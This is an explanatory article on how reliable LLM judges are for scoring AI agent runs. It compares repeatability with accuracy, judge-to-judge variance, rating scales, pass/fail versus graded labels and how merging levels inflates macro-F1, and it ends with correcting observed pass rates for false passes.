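A judge that gives every run a 4 is perfectly repeatable but of little use, like the earlier judge that checked only for an email. Its repeat scores agree 100% of the time, but alpha is undefined because the disagreement expected by chance is zero when every score is the same.

Real judges can also be stable without being accurate. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026) tested two small models, LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, which each scored 300 answers three times on a scale from 0 to 100. Nine people scored the same answers and agreed closely, with an average correlation of 0.967 between pairs. The study compared the models' scores with the people's average scores.

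| | LLaMA-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Same score in all three readings | 97.3% | 92.3% |
| Correlation with people | 0.275 | 0.340 |
| Average error, in points | 27.7 | 18.6 |
| Average overrating, in points | 23.0 | 9.5 |

The more repeatable judge was less accurate. The two judges' scores correlated more strongly with each other (0.531) than with people's scores, so agreement between judges can partly reflect shared mistakes. Both judges are small, dated models, and a version of GPT-2 wrote the answers, so the low correlations are weak evidence about current judges. Still, the result shows that a developer cannot infer a judge's accuracy from its repeatability.

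### Changing the judge

Different judges usually disagree with each other more than one judge disagrees with itself. Dalerci and colleagues compared GPT-4o Mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Mistral Large 3, and found that scores varied two to four times as much between the three models as between repeated readings by GPT-4o Mini. When scoring whether answers were faithful to their sources, GPT-4o Mini gave the lowest score on 90% of the items. It rejected claims that the source did not state explicitly, while Llama accepted reasonable inferences. In the hotel task, one judge might accept "free cancellation until 6 June" as refundable, while another might reject it because the word "refundable" is missing.

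Sunkavalli's study separates these sources of variation. The 12 judges each marked 977 Brazilian student essays three times, on a scale from 0 to 1,000. The variance in the marks divided up as follows:

| Source of variation | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Differences between essays and essay topics | 60.2% |
| Some judges being stricter than others overall | 16.7% |
| Judges disagreeing about particular essays or topics | 15.3% |
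| The same judge changing its mark on a repeat | 7.8% |

On average, the strictest judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored essays 189 points below the human scores, and the most lenient, Llama 3.3 70B, scored them 30 points above. A gap that large can easily change whether an essay passes. But all 12 judges had similar correlations with the human scores, between 0.47 and 0.56, because adding a constant to every score doesn't change the correlation.

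The human scores came from essay-correction websites, so they are an imperfect standard, but the 219-point gap between the judges does not depend on them. In a second test, on English essays, the judges' average marks spanned 15% to 33% of the score range, while two trained people differed by about 1%.

Upgrading a judge can have a similar effect to replacing it. Sunkavalli tested five model changes, such as from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6, and all of them shifted the average mark, by up to 133 points. A developer who upgraded the judge halfway through a comparison could mistake this shift for a change in the agents. Sunkavalli recommends having people mark 30 to 100 essays and using their marks to correct each judge's offset. In the worst case, this correction reduced the share of false failures at a pass mark from 56% to 10%. It did not remove disagreements about particular essays.

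### Changing the scale and the prompt

Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, tested these choices with ten recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Kimi K3. In the first of two experiments, the judges rated 501 sentences for sentiment and 521 for toxicity. They used four numeric scales: 1 to 7, −3 to 3, 0 to 1 with two decimals, and 0 to 100. The experiment also used three prompts: a bare instruction, a short guide with three examples, and a long guide that described the levels and gave more examples.

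Vaugrante and Hagendorff combined every model, scale and prompt to produce 120 judge designs for each task. They converted all the ratings to the 1-to-7 scale and compared them with average ratings from 10 people for sentiment and 15 for toxicity.

Most designs' average ratings were close to the human averages, differing by 0.11 points on average. Errors on individual sentences were larger, at 0.37 points for sentiment and 0.61 for toxicity. The average error per sentence was 0.44 points on the two finer scales and 0.55 on the two seven-level scales.

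Part of that gap comes from the −3-to-3 scale. Without it, the figures are 0.51 points for the 1-to-7 scale and about 0.44 for the finer scales. Rounding probably explains some of the rest, because the human averages include values such as 4.6, which whole-number marks from 1 to 7 cannot match.

Changing only the scale moved one design's average toxicity rating by 0.93 points, or 15.5% of the range, again because of the −3-to-3 scale. Vaugrante and Hagendorff suggest that judges read its zero as "neutral", while the midpoint of the human scale meant "moderately toxic". A judge that gave a harmless sentence a 0 would therefore greatly overrate its toxicity. Longer prompts reduced the problem, and without this scale the largest shift was 0.29 points. What the numbers meant seems to have mattered more than how many there were. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) also tests whether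 one judge's scores stay consistent when the scale changes.

Changing only the model moved the average rating by up to 0.39 points for sentiment and 0.53 for toxicity. No model agreed best with people across every combination of scale and prompt. For toxicity, GLM-5.3 ranked first in four of the 12 combinations but ninth in two others. A developer who tests judges with only one scale and one prompt may therefore choose a model that does badly with a different scale or prompt.

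### Binary verdicts with similar accuracy and different errors

In the second experiment, the judges gave binary labels. They saw 600 difficult questions, each with Gemini 3.1 Pro's answer and the correct answer, and decided whether Gemini was right. Vaugrante and Hagendorff again varied the judge model and prompt length. They also tested two levels of reasoning effort, which controls how much a model works through a problem before it answers. Accuracy averaged 96.5% across the 60 designs and ranged from 92.7% to 98.3%. Lower reasoning effort made almost no difference.

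Two judges with similar accuracy made different kinds of mistakes. GPT-5.6 Terra was 95.6% accurate and Gemini 3.7 Flash was 94.1% accurate. Vaugrante and Hagendorff define leniency as the share of a judge's errors that accept a wrong answer, and it was 41.1% for GPT-5.6 Terra and 97.2% for Gemini 3.7 Flash. Over 3,600 verdicts each, that works out to about 65 wrong answers accepted by GPT-5.6 Terra and 208 by Gemini 3.7 Flash. Gemini's leniency may partly reflect a preference for answers from a related model.

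Prompt length had a similar effect. Leniency fell from 81.3% with the bare prompt to 52.4% with the long one. The underlying counts show that this was not simply an improvement:

| Errors in 12,000 verdicts | Bare prompt | Long prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers accepted | about 330 | about 249 |
| Correct answers rejected | about 76 | about 226 |
| Total | 406 | 475 |

The long prompt also set a stricter standard, telling the judge to check the reasoning and to reject an answer for one critical error, even if the final result looked plausible. Some of the extra rejections may therefore have happened because judges followed their instructions. The same could happen in the hotel task if a developer added an instruction that any unmet requirement means failure.

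The 60 designs disagreed mostly on a small group of answers. All 60 gave the same verdict on 429 of the 600 answers, and at least 90% agreed on another 124. The remaining 47 answers accounted for 1,004 of the 1,267 errors. Two designs that differed only in the model disagreed on these 47 answers 36.5% of the time, compared with 4.1% over the full set.

The researchers' method for deciding which verdicts were correct exaggerates both the accuracy and this concentration. They treated the majority verdict as correct when at least 90% of the designs agreed, and checked only the other 47 answers by hand. By definition, the judges made no errors on the 429 unanimous answers and could make few on the next 124. If nearly all the judges shared a mistake, the study would count it as correct. The differences in leniency and the high rate of disagreement on ambiguous answers are more informative than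 the 96.5%.

The two experiments do not show whether pass/fail labels are more reproducible than graded scores, because they tested the formats on different tasks. The graded task was to rate the tone of a sentence, and the pass/fail task was to compare an answer with a known solution. A fair comparison would require the same judges to label the same work both ways. Neither task is much like the hotel search, which has several requirements and no single correct answer.

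### Averaging repeated scores

A developer can reduce random variation by asking the same judge several times and averaging the scores. If a single score has reliability $r$ and the errors are independent, the average of $k$ scores has reliability

$$r_k = \frac{kr}{1 + (k-1)r}$$

In *Can LLMs Do Rocket Science?* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 20 spaceflight strategies five times each. The intraclass correlation was 0.748 for a single score and 0.937 for the average of five, as the formula predicts. If repeat variation were the only noise in the earlier comparison of two agents, averaging five scores would reduce the runs needed per agent from about 233 to 186. The developer would pay for five judge calls per run, which makes sense if running the agent costs much more than judging it.

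Averaging one judge's repeated scores does not remove its bias. In Sunkavalli's essay data, averaging unlimited repeats would eliminate only the 7.8% of the variance that came from differences between repeats. The judge's overall strictness would remain, and so would its tendency to score particular essays unusually high or low.

Averaging ratings from different models can cancel some of those errors. In Vaugrante and Hagendorff's rating tasks, groups of three judges using different models had an average bias 35% to 37% smaller than a single judge's. The prompts and scales could also differ within a group, but most of the benefit came from using different models. Adding a fourth or fifth judge helped only slightly.

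### Using the judge's probabilities

A developer who can see the probability a judge assigns to each mark can compute a probability-weighted mean, like the 4.1 and 3.3 in the earlier example, from one call instead of sampling repeatedly.

*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) compared this mean with the most likely mark, using GPT-4o and three smaller models on pairs of answers with known human preferences. The mean was more accurate in 92 of 120 comparisons across models, datasets and ways of asking for the judgement.

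Ties explain most of the difference. On one benchmark, GPT-4o marked answers from 1 to 9 without writing out its reasons. Comparing its most likely marks identified the better answer 84.0% of the time, with ties counted as half right, while comparing its mean marks did so 88.0% of the time. The most likely marks tied on 17% of the pairs, and the means were right on 72% of those. Scoring 72% instead of 50% on the tied pairs adds about 3.7 points, nearly all of the 4-point gain.

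Adding levels alone did not reduce ties. On a scale from 1 to 99, GPT-4o's most likely marks tied on 20% of the pairs, slightly more than on the shorter scale. When Wang and colleagues instead used the mean of the judge's probability distribution, rounded to the nearest whole mark, ties fell from 16% on the shorter scale to 3% on the longer one. The probabilities captured differences that the most likely mark missed, even with 99 levels. They are less useful if the judge writes out its reasons first, because it then tends to put nearly all the probability on one mark.

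These judges are now old, and the tests measured how well they predicted which of two answers people preferred, not what score an answer deserved. The mean scores could therefore rank two hotel lists correctly and still be too high for both.

### Seven passes out of ten

Developers can also combine repeated pass/fail verdicts, most simply by taking the majority. In *Rating Roulette*, taking the majority of three runs raised accuracy on the summary task by 1.2 to 2.5 percentage points over an average single run. Turning off random sampling made each judge's answers constant, but accuracy was below the single-run average by at most 0.7 points. That drop is too small to show that turning off sampling makes a judge worse.

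Close cases may need more votes. Yagubyan found that it took an average of 11 votes for the majority to have a 95% chance of matching the result of 50 votes, and 15 for the least stable pairs. But the result of 50 votes is only the judge's usual answer, which can be wrong. If a judge has a 70% chance of wrongly passing the hotel run each time, a majority of 11 will wrongly pass it about 92% of the time.

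Recording the share of passes preserves more information than recording only the majority label. If a judge passes the same work in seven of ten readings, the work scores 0.7, a graded score made from binary labels. This score is rough, since the judge's long-run pass rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.4 to 0.9.

Like a judge's stated probability of success, this score measures the judge's certainty rather than the quality of the work. If the rubric requires all three hotels to be refundable and one clearly isn't, a reliable judge will fail the run ten times out of ten, just as it will the crashed run. Repeating the question therefore does not recover the partial credit a graded score would give.

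Over repeated judgments, the share of passes can follow quality when the work is near the cutoff for passing. If a judge has a noisy impression of overall quality and passes anything above the cutoff, slightly better work will pass slightly more often. Far from the cutoff, work gets the same label nearly every time, 0 if it is below and 1 if it is above. The more repeatable the judge is, the narrower the range in which the share of passes can distinguish better work from worse.

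## Agreement with people as the number of levels changes

A judge can give the same labels every time and still disagree with experts, so a developer also needs to know which kind of label better matches people's judgements. Many practitioners favour pass/fail, and Hamel Husain's guide *AI Evals*, on hamel.dev, sets out the argument for it. Husain and Shreya Shankar teach a course on evaluating AI products that more than 5,000 engineers and product managers have taken.

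Husain gives four reasons for choosing pass/fail over marks from 1 to 5. People disagree about the difference between neighbouring marks, such as a 3 and a 4. They often choose middle marks to avoid hard decisions. Graded marks need larger samples to show a difference. A pass/fail label also forces people to decide what counts as good enough. Husain calls these "sharp opinions about what works in most cases" rather than universal truths.

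The grocery-delivery company Instacart built LACE, a system in which language models judge customer-support chats. In *Turbocharging Customer Support Chatbot Development with LLM-Based Automated Evaluation*, Wu says that true-or-false answers agreed better with people than scores on a 1-to-10 scale, were more consistent and needed less work on the prompts. Wu gives no figures, so the size of the advantage is unclear.

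### Do the practitioners' reasons hold up?

Neighbouring marks do cause trouble, and adding levels can make it worse. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, 12 judges scored pairs of responses to 5,000 prompts, once from 1 to 5 and once from 1 to 10. GPT-4's preferences served as the standard. Two of the judges show how differently extra levels can work:

| Judge | Scale | Preferred response scored higher | Tie | Preferred response scored lower |
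|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 1 to 5 | 50.1% | 42.5% | 7.4% |
| Llama 70B | 1 to 10 | 61.2% | 27.1% | 11.7% |
| InternLM2.5 20B | 1 to 5 | 16.9% | 69.0% | 14.1% |
| InternLM2.5 20B | 1 to 10 | 34.3% | 33.8% | 31.9% |

Doubling the number of levels to ten broke many of Llama's ties, mostly correctly. It broke even more of InternLM's ties, but about half of them incorrectly, so the extra levels added little except noise to that judge's scores. Of the 12 judges, seven gained more correct orderings than incorrect ones, and five gained more incorrect ones. These models are old, and the result is evidence against using ten levels but doesn't show that two are better than five.

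Pass/fail labels also don't make a subjective question objective. LACE was nearly perfect at judging whether a chatbot was professional, and over 90% accurate on criteria that require knowledge of how Instacart works. It had the most trouble judging conciseness, even though it only had to choose true or false. People disagree about how short an answer must be to count as concise, and the models were often stricter than people. Instacart now uses the conciseness criterion only to spot large changes.

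The worry about middle marks seems to apply more to people than to models, whose scores tend to bunch near the top of the scale. On the 1-to-10 scale, two of the 12 judges, Qwen2.5 70B and Selene-1, gave even the rejected responses average scores between 7 and 8. A pass/fail label wouldn't necessarily fix this, because a lenient judge can also pass nearly everything.

The claim about sample size is mostly wrong. In the earlier calculation, scores from 1 to 5 needed fewer runs per agent than pass/fail labels, except when the scores were much noisier.

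Forcing a pass/fail decision saves the time people would spend debating whether a run deserves a 3 or a 4. But two people can still disagree about the hotel run unless the rubric specifies whether one unmet requirement means failure.

Husain deals with this by keeping the questions narrow. Each check covers one kind of failure. To measure gradual progress, a developer can count how many of five expected facts an answer includes, with a separate yes or no for each. The argument is therefore strongest for single criteria. Even a single criterion can be partly met, as when two of three hotels are refundable, so the judge needs either a middle level or a rule for such cases.

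### Two levels against three on research reports

*ResearchRubrics* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared two-level with three-level labels for individual criteria. It tested deep research agents, which search the web and write long reports, from OpenAI, Google and Perplexity. The benchmark has 101 prompts and 2,593 criteria, all written by people, with 20 to 43 per prompt. A judge marks each criterion as satisfied, partially satisfied or not satisfied.

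Each criterion has a weight from −5 to 5. Weights of 4 and 5 mark requirements that a report must meet, and negative weights penalise mistakes. The score for task $k$ is

$$S_k = \frac{\sum_i w_i m_i}{\sum_{i:\,w_i>0} w_i}$$

where $w_i$ is the weight of criterion $i$, and $m_i$ is 1 if the report satisfies it, 0.5 if it does so partially and 0 if it doesn't. The bottom of the fraction is the highest possible total.

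Suppose the hotel task has five requirements with a weight of 5 each, and a penalty of −3 for telling the user that a non-refundable hotel is refundable. The agent meets four requirements, partially meets the one about refunds, and makes the false statement. Its score is (20 + 2.5 − 3)/25, or 0.78. Without partial credit, it is (20 − 3)/25, or 0.68.

Nine experts labelled the agents' 303 responses, and Sharma and colleagues compared the experts' labels with those of three judges. To get two-level labels, they counted every "partially satisfied" as "not satisfied". Macro-F1 between the judges and the experts was 0.72 to 0.76 with two levels and 0.53 to 0.57 with three.

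The three agents came out in the same order either way:

| Agent | Score with three levels | Score with two levels |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Deep Research | 67.7% | 61.5% |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 66.4% | 59.7% |
| Perplexity Deep Research | 56.6% | 48.7% |

Sharma and colleagues conclude that partial credit adds ambiguity without separating the agents any better.

In *DRBench Pro*, Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern with Gemini 2.5 Pro and two newer judges. Their benchmark has 144 research tasks and 44,102 criteria. Each criterion tests whether a report covers one relationship between two topics, taken from Wikipedia. They compared the three judges with human labels on 3,695 verdicts from 12 reports, again counting partial as not satisfied for the two-level version. They calculated macro-F1 for each report and averaged the results.

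| Benchmark | Judge | Macro-F1, two levels | Macro-F1, three levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| *ResearchRubrics* | GPT-5 | 0.72–0.73 | 0.54–0.55 |
| *ResearchRubrics* | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.72–0.74 | 0.53 |
| *ResearchRubrics* | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.72–0.76 | 0.56–0.57 |
| *DRBench Pro* | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.89 | 0.81 |
| *DRBench Pro* | Qwen 3.8 Max | 0.84 | 0.72 |
| *DRBench Pro* | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.87 | 0.63 |

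Every judge agreed better with people when scoring used two levels, which is partly why Huang and colleagues chose two-level scoring for their benchmark. Their judge still returns three levels, which they then convert to two.

The unchanged order of the agents in *ResearchRubrics* is weak evidence that partial credit is useless. There were only three agents, and both sets of scores came from the same verdicts. Removing the half marks lowered the agents' scores by similar amounts (6.2, 6.7 and 7.9 percentage points), so partial credit had little chance to change the order. A harder test would compare an agent that often half-finishes its work with one that either succeeds or fails completely.

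### How merging levels raises agreement

The higher macro-F1 is also less informative than it looks. In both studies, the judges gave three-level verdicts and the researchers merged two of the levels afterwards. Merging can never lower raw agreement, because labels that matched before still match and some that differed now match too.

An invented example with 100 criteria shows how much difference this can make:

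| | Judge: satisfied | Judge: partial | Judge: not satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Person: satisfied** | 40 | 8 | 2 |
| **Person: partial** | 8 | 6 | 6 |
| **Person: not satisfied** | 2 | 6 | 22 |

The person and the judge agree on 40 + 6 + 22 = 68 of the 100 criteria, so raw agreement is 68%. Both use "satisfied" 50 times, "partial" 20 times and "not satisfied" 30 times. Because these totals match, each label's precision, recall and F1 are equal: 40/50 = 0.80 for satisfied, 6/20 = 0.30 for partial and 22/30 = 0.73 for not satisfied. Macro-F1, the average of the three F1 scores, is 0.61.

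Now merge partial into not satisfied:

| | Judge: satisfied | Judge: not satisfied |
|---|---|---|
| **Person: satisfied** | 40 | 10 |
| **Person: not satisfied** | 10 | 40 |

The 12 criteria on which one rater chose "partial" and the other "not satisfied" now count as agreements, although neither rater has changed a judgement. Raw agreement rises to 80%, and F1 is 40/50 = 0.80 for both labels, so macro-F1 rises from 0.61 to 0.80.

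Macro-F1 rises so much because it gives each label equal weight. The person labeled only 20 of the 100 criteria partial, but the poor F1 of 0.30 on that label counts for a third of the average until merging removes it.

Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, also ranks the two-level scale above the three-level one. With three levels, expected agreement is 0.5² + 0.2² + 0.3² = 0.38, so kappa is (0.68 − 0.38)/0.62, or 0.48. With two levels, expected agreement is 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.50, so kappa is (0.80 − 0.50)/0.50, or 0.60.

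Quadratic weighted kappa reverses the ranking. It gives a penalty of 1 to a disagreement between neighbouring levels and 4 to a disagreement between "satisfied" and "not satisfied". The table has 28 disagreements of the first kind and 4 of the second, so the average penalty is (28 × 1 + 4 × 4)/100 = 0.44. By chance, 32% of pairs would be one level apart and 30% would be two apart, so the expected penalty is 0.32 + 4 × 0.30 = 1.52. Weighted kappa is therefore 1 − 0.44/1.52 = 0.71, higher than the 0.60 for two levels.

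On the same 100 pairs of judgements, two levels score higher on macro-F1 and plain kappa, while three levels score higher on weighted kappa. Weighted kappa isn't neutral either, because it gives most of the credit for a near miss, while the two-level kappa gives no credit for any miss.

Merging labels can raise macro-F1 substantially even for a judge that guesses at random. If the three labels are equally common, such a judge has a macro-F1 of 0.33. After merging, its F1 is 0.33 for "satisfied" and 0.67 for everything else, so its macro-F1 rises to 0.50. This gain of 17 points is close to the average gain of about 18.5 points in *ResearchRubrics*. Real judges don't guess at random and their labels aren't equally common, so this calculation doesn't measure how much of the observed gain came from merging. But a gain of this size doesn't necessarily mean that the judges handle yes-or-no questions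 better.

Merging levels can also change which judge agrees best with people. In *DRBench Pro*, Qwen 3.8 Max agreed with people much more closely than DeepSeek V4 Pro with three levels (0.72 against 0.63), but slightly less closely with two. DeepSeek was probably good at recognising satisfied criteria but poor at separating partial ones from unsatisfied ones, which doesn't matter once those two levels are merged. Qwen is the better choice for giving partial credit, and DeepSeek is slightly better for judging only whether a report fully meets each criterion.

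People had little trouble applying the middle level in *DRBench Pro*. Two annotators labelled each criterion independently, and Cohen's kappa between them was 0.84 on the three levels, before a third person settled the disagreements. The instructions defined the middle level quite precisely. A report partially satisfied a criterion if it covered a substantive part but left out an essential detail, and merely mentioning a related topic didn't count. So the line between neighbouring levels needn't be subjective for factual criteria like these. Huang and colleagues gave their judge a similar definition, and Gemini 2.5 Pro reached a macro-F1 of 0.81 on three levels, higher than any judge reached on two levels in *ResearchRubrics*. The reports and criteria differed between the benchmarks, but the kind of criterion evidently matters at least as much as the number of levels.

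The merged results do support the narrower claim that these judges were better at telling fully satisfied criteria from the rest than at placing every criterion on the right level. A developer who has three-level verdicts but doesn't trust the middle level can safely merge it with the lowest, as long as half-met requirements don't need credit.

### Scales from 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100

*Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) avoids the merging problem because its raters scored the same items separately on each scale. Twelve graduate students and six models scored 150 items, drawn equally from six benchmarks, on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. The students used the scales in random order, with the items shuffled each time.

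Li and colleagues averaged the people's scores and the models' scores for each item, then calculated the absolute-agreement form of the intraclass correlation (ICC) between the two averages. Over all 150 items, the ICC was 0.853 on the 0-to-5 scale, 0.805 on the 0-to-10 scale and 0.840 on the 0-to-100 scale. The average gap between people and models was 11.1%, 12.2% and 11.5% of the scale's range, respectively.

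These differences are small. With 150 items, an ICC of 0.853 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.80 to 0.89, which includes the results for the other two scales. Using the same items throughout makes the comparison more precise than that interval suggests, but the 0.013 gap between the shortest and longest scales is still too small to mean much. Fewer levels also didn't always improve agreement, since the 0-to-10 scale did worse than the 0-to-100 scale.

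What the raters were scoring mattered far more than the scale:

| Benchmark | What raters scored | ICC, 0 to 5 | ICC, 0 to 10 | ICC, 0 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STS-B | Similarity of two sentences | 0.905 | 0.878 | 0.928 |
| MoralChoice | Moral judgements | 0.891 | 0.843 | 0.857 |
| ToxiGen | Toxicity | 0.862 | 0.832 | 0.834 |
| SummEval | Quality of a summary | 0.582 | 0.463 | 0.567 |
| TruthfulQA | Truthfulness of an answer | 0.565 | 0.404 | 0.476 |
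| MT-Bench | Quality of an open-ended answer | 0.517 | 0.570 | 0.470 |

The 0-to-5 scale agreed best with people on four of the six benchmarks. The longest scale agreed best on sentence similarity. The 0-to-10 scale was the weakest overall but agreed best on MT-Bench, the benchmark closest to an open-ended agent task. Each row covers only 25 items, so its ranking of the scales is uncertain. Agreement fell from about 0.9 for similarity to about 0.5 for open-ended answers, a much larger difference than any between scales.

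The choice of judge mattered more than the choice of scale. On the 0-to-5 scale, the ICC with people was 0.816 for GPT-4o and 0.596 for Mistral 7B. GPT-4o, Qwen and DeepSeek each agreed most with people on that scale. Gemini and Mistral agreed most on the 0-to-100 scale, and Llama's result was the same on both.

Li and colleagues also checked whether each judge's scores stayed the same across scales after conversion to a common range. The average ICC was 0.958 for MoralChoice but only 0.740 for MT-Bench, where Mistral's was 0.479. So a judge that gives an open-ended answer 4 out of 5 may not give it 80 out of 100, and a developer can't convert scores between scales by multiplying.

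The people's scores help test the claim that grading is subjective. For MT-Bench on the 0-to-5 scale, the average of the 12 people's scores had a reliability of 0.899, compared with 0.632 for the average of the six models' scores. The averaging formula in the previous section gives a reliability of about 0.43 for one person and 0.22 for one model, so the models disagreed with each other even more than the people did. For sentence similarity, the same calculation gives about 0.79 for one person and 0.84 for one model. Husain's worry about individual annotators therefore seems justified for open-ended answers, although averaging a dozen people's scores largely solves the problem.

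This experiment can't settle the pass/fail question because it had no binary scale. It also let raters use fractions, so the 0-to-5 scale can be just as fine as the 0-to-100 scale. For example, 3.7 on the first is equivalent to 74 on the second. The experiment therefore tested the range of numbers that raters see, not how many levels they can choose from.

### When more than one label is defensible

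All these comparisons treat one label, or one average, as the right answer for each item. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) argue that this is often a mistake, because instructions can have several valid readings and a careful rater may consider more than one label reasonable. They call this rating indeterminacy.

Suppose one of the hotels is a 25-minute walk from the venue, and the rubric asks whether it is "near". Of ten experts, four think that only "yes" is reasonable, two think that only "no" is, and four would accept either. A form that offers only "yes" and "no" forces those last four to pick one. If $f$ is the share of them who pick "yes", the share of "yes" answers overall is

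$$0.4 + 0.4f$$

This can range from 40% to 80%. If all four pick "no", the majority label is "no", and if all four pick "yes", it is "yes". A judge with the same mix of views as the experts could therefore appear to disagree with them because it resolves the ambiguity the other way. Another judge could appear to agree with them because it happens to make forced choices in a similar way.

An earlier version of the paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025), separates three sources of variation in people's labels:

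$$O = F\,(E\,\theta)$$

Here $\theta$ is the share of people who would accept each set of labels after careful thought. The matrix $E$ adds mistakes, such as overlooking a reasonable label, and $F$ describes how people choose one label from the set they accept. $O$ is the resulting distribution of forced choices that a researcher sees. In the hotel example, $E$ makes no changes and $f$ is part of $F$. A researcher with only $O$ can't tell whether a split vote reflects real disagreement, careless mistakes or people who would accept either answer.

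Guerdan and colleagues recommend asking raters for every label they consider reasonable. They tested this on 11 rating tasks with nine commercial models. Judges chosen the usual way, by asking raters for one label and picking the judge that matches it best, performed as much as 31% worse than judges chosen with sets of labels.

This weakens the claim that a binary choice forces clarity. When the rubric is unclear, raters must still answer, and their answer hides their uncertainty. Longer scales also hide uncertainty if raters must pick one mark. An expert who thinks the hotel run could fairly get a 3 or a 4 has to choose one, and a judge that chooses the other will look wrong.

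According to the earlier version of the paper, adding "maybe" to "yes" and "no" solves the problem for a binary question, provided that raters always use it when both answers are reasonable. But "maybe" and "partially satisfied" mean different things. If two of the three hotels are clearly refundable and one clearly isn't, the refund requirement is partially satisfied. If a hotel's cancellation terms are ambiguous, the right label may be "maybe". A middle level that covers both cases invites the evasion Husain complains about, because raters can use it for either half-finished work or their own indecision. A rubric can keep partial credit and add a separate label for unclear cases.

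### What a fair comparison would need

A fair test would have judges label the same work in each format, using a separate prompt for each. People would also need to label it separately in each format, because someone who has just given a 4 may turn it into a pass without thinking again. Merging graded labels into pass or fail afterwards can't show whether a direct yes-or-no question makes the judge more careful or more accurate, as the practitioners claim.

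The test would also have to measure both formats against the same target. Comparing two-level agreement with three-level agreement changes the person's labels as well as the judge's. In the example of 100 criteria, a common target could be the person's three-level verdicts, scored as 1, 0.5 and 0. These scores average 0.88 on criteria the judge labels "satisfied", 0.55 on those it labels "partial" and 0.17 on those it labels "not satisfied". The judge's three labels account for 51% of the variance in the person's scores. After "partial" is merged with "not satisfied", the averages for the two remaining labels are 0.88 and 0.32, and the labels account for only 41%.

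Merging levels can never help on a fixed target like this, because it only discards information. A judge that answered yes-or-no questions directly could still beat the 51% if its answers were accurate enough. A target with three values might seem to favour graded labels, so a developer should choose the target to suit the decision. To find out which agent does better work, a developer could check how often each format puts two runs in the same order as experts do. If the question is whether a traveller could use the hotel list, the target should be the experts' decision to accept or reject it, and the developer would set a pass mark for the graded scores before comparing the formats.

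*Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* comes closest to such a test, and its results depend on the target. The researchers asked judges to score responses from 1 to 10 and, separately, to say whether each response was good. For the second question, they used the probability that the judge assigned to "yes" as the score. Among judges that could follow the yes-or-no prompt, these probabilities identified the better of two responses at least as well as the 1-to-10 scores did, and improved average accuracy by up to five percentage points. Some of that advantage arose because the 1-to-10 scores often tied and the researchers broke ties at random.

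The yes-or-no question was much worse than the 1-to-10 scale at predicting how people or GPT-4 had rated single responses from 1 to 5. The strongest judges' 1-to-10 scores had an average correlation of nearly 0.6 with those ratings. The "yes" probabilities had lower correlations because most of them were close to 0 or 1, so they differed little between fair and very good responses. The comparison favours the 1-to-10 scale because the ratings were also graded. A plain pass or fail label carries less information than a probability, so it would have produced more ties between responses.

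## False passes and false failures in judging agent runs

A pass/fail judge can make two kinds of mistakes. A false pass is a failed run that the judge passes, such as the hotel run if the judge doesn't notice that one hotel is non-refundable. A false failure is a good run that the judge fails, such as a list of three refundable hotels that it rejects because one page says "free cancellation" instead of "refundable". A false pass could cost a traveller money, and it rewards bad work if the developer trains the agent on the verdicts. A false failure makes a good agent look worse than it is.

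The false-pass rate is the share of failed runs that the judge passes. The true-pass rate, also called recall, is the share of successful runs that it passes. Accuracy mixes the two, so judges with similar accuracy can make different mistakes, as GPT-5.6 Terra and Gemini 3.7 Flash did. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, compared 30 judges on 931 runs by phone agents. People had labelled 492 of the runs as successes and 439 as failures. Two of the judges, which used different models and prompts, had almost the same accuracy:

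| | Qwen2.5-VL-72B judge | Claude Sonnet 4.5 judge |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 84.9% | 84.7% |
| Good runs failed | about 23 of 492 | about 106 of 492 |
| Failed runs passed | about 118 of 439 | about 36 of 439 |
| False-pass rate | 27% | 8% |

### From the judge's pass rate to the true success rate

Suppose an agent truly succeeds on a share $p$ of its tasks, and the judge has a true-pass rate $t$ and a false-pass rate $f$. The judge passes a share $t$ of the good runs and a share $f$ of the failed ones, so the pass rate that a developer observes is

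$$q = tp + f(1-p) = f + (t-f)\,p$$

Solving for $p$ gives the true success rate:

$$p = \frac{q-f}{t-f}$$

This is the Rogan–Gladen correction, which epidemiologists use to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. It works only if the judge passes successful runs more often than failed ones. If $t$ and $f$ are close together, small errors in the inputs cause large errors in $p$. When $t - f$ is 0.2, an error of one percentage point in $q$ causes an error of five points in $p$.

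The correction also needs the judge's error rates for the specific agent being judged. Suppose one agent truly succeeds on 30% of tasks and a weaker one on 20%. The judge passes 80% of both agents' successful runs, but it passes 15% of the stronger agent's failed runs and 8% of the weaker agent's.

| | Stronger agent | Weaker agent |
|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 30% | 20% |
| Good runs passed, as a share of all runs | 0.80 × 0.30 = 24% | 0.80 × 0.20 = 16% |
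| Failed runs passed, as a share of all runs | 0.15 × 0.70 = 10.5% | 0.08 × 0.80 = 6.4% |
| Observed pass rate | 34.5% | 22.4% |

Using the judge's error rates on the stronger agent's runs, that agent's corrected success rate is (0.345 − 0.15)/(0.80 − 0.15), or 30%. But a developer may have expert labels only for the weaker agent, perhaps because it is the previous version. Using the false-pass rate from the weaker agent's runs instead raises the stronger agent's corrected rate to (0.345 − 0.08)/(0.80 − 0.08), or about 37%.

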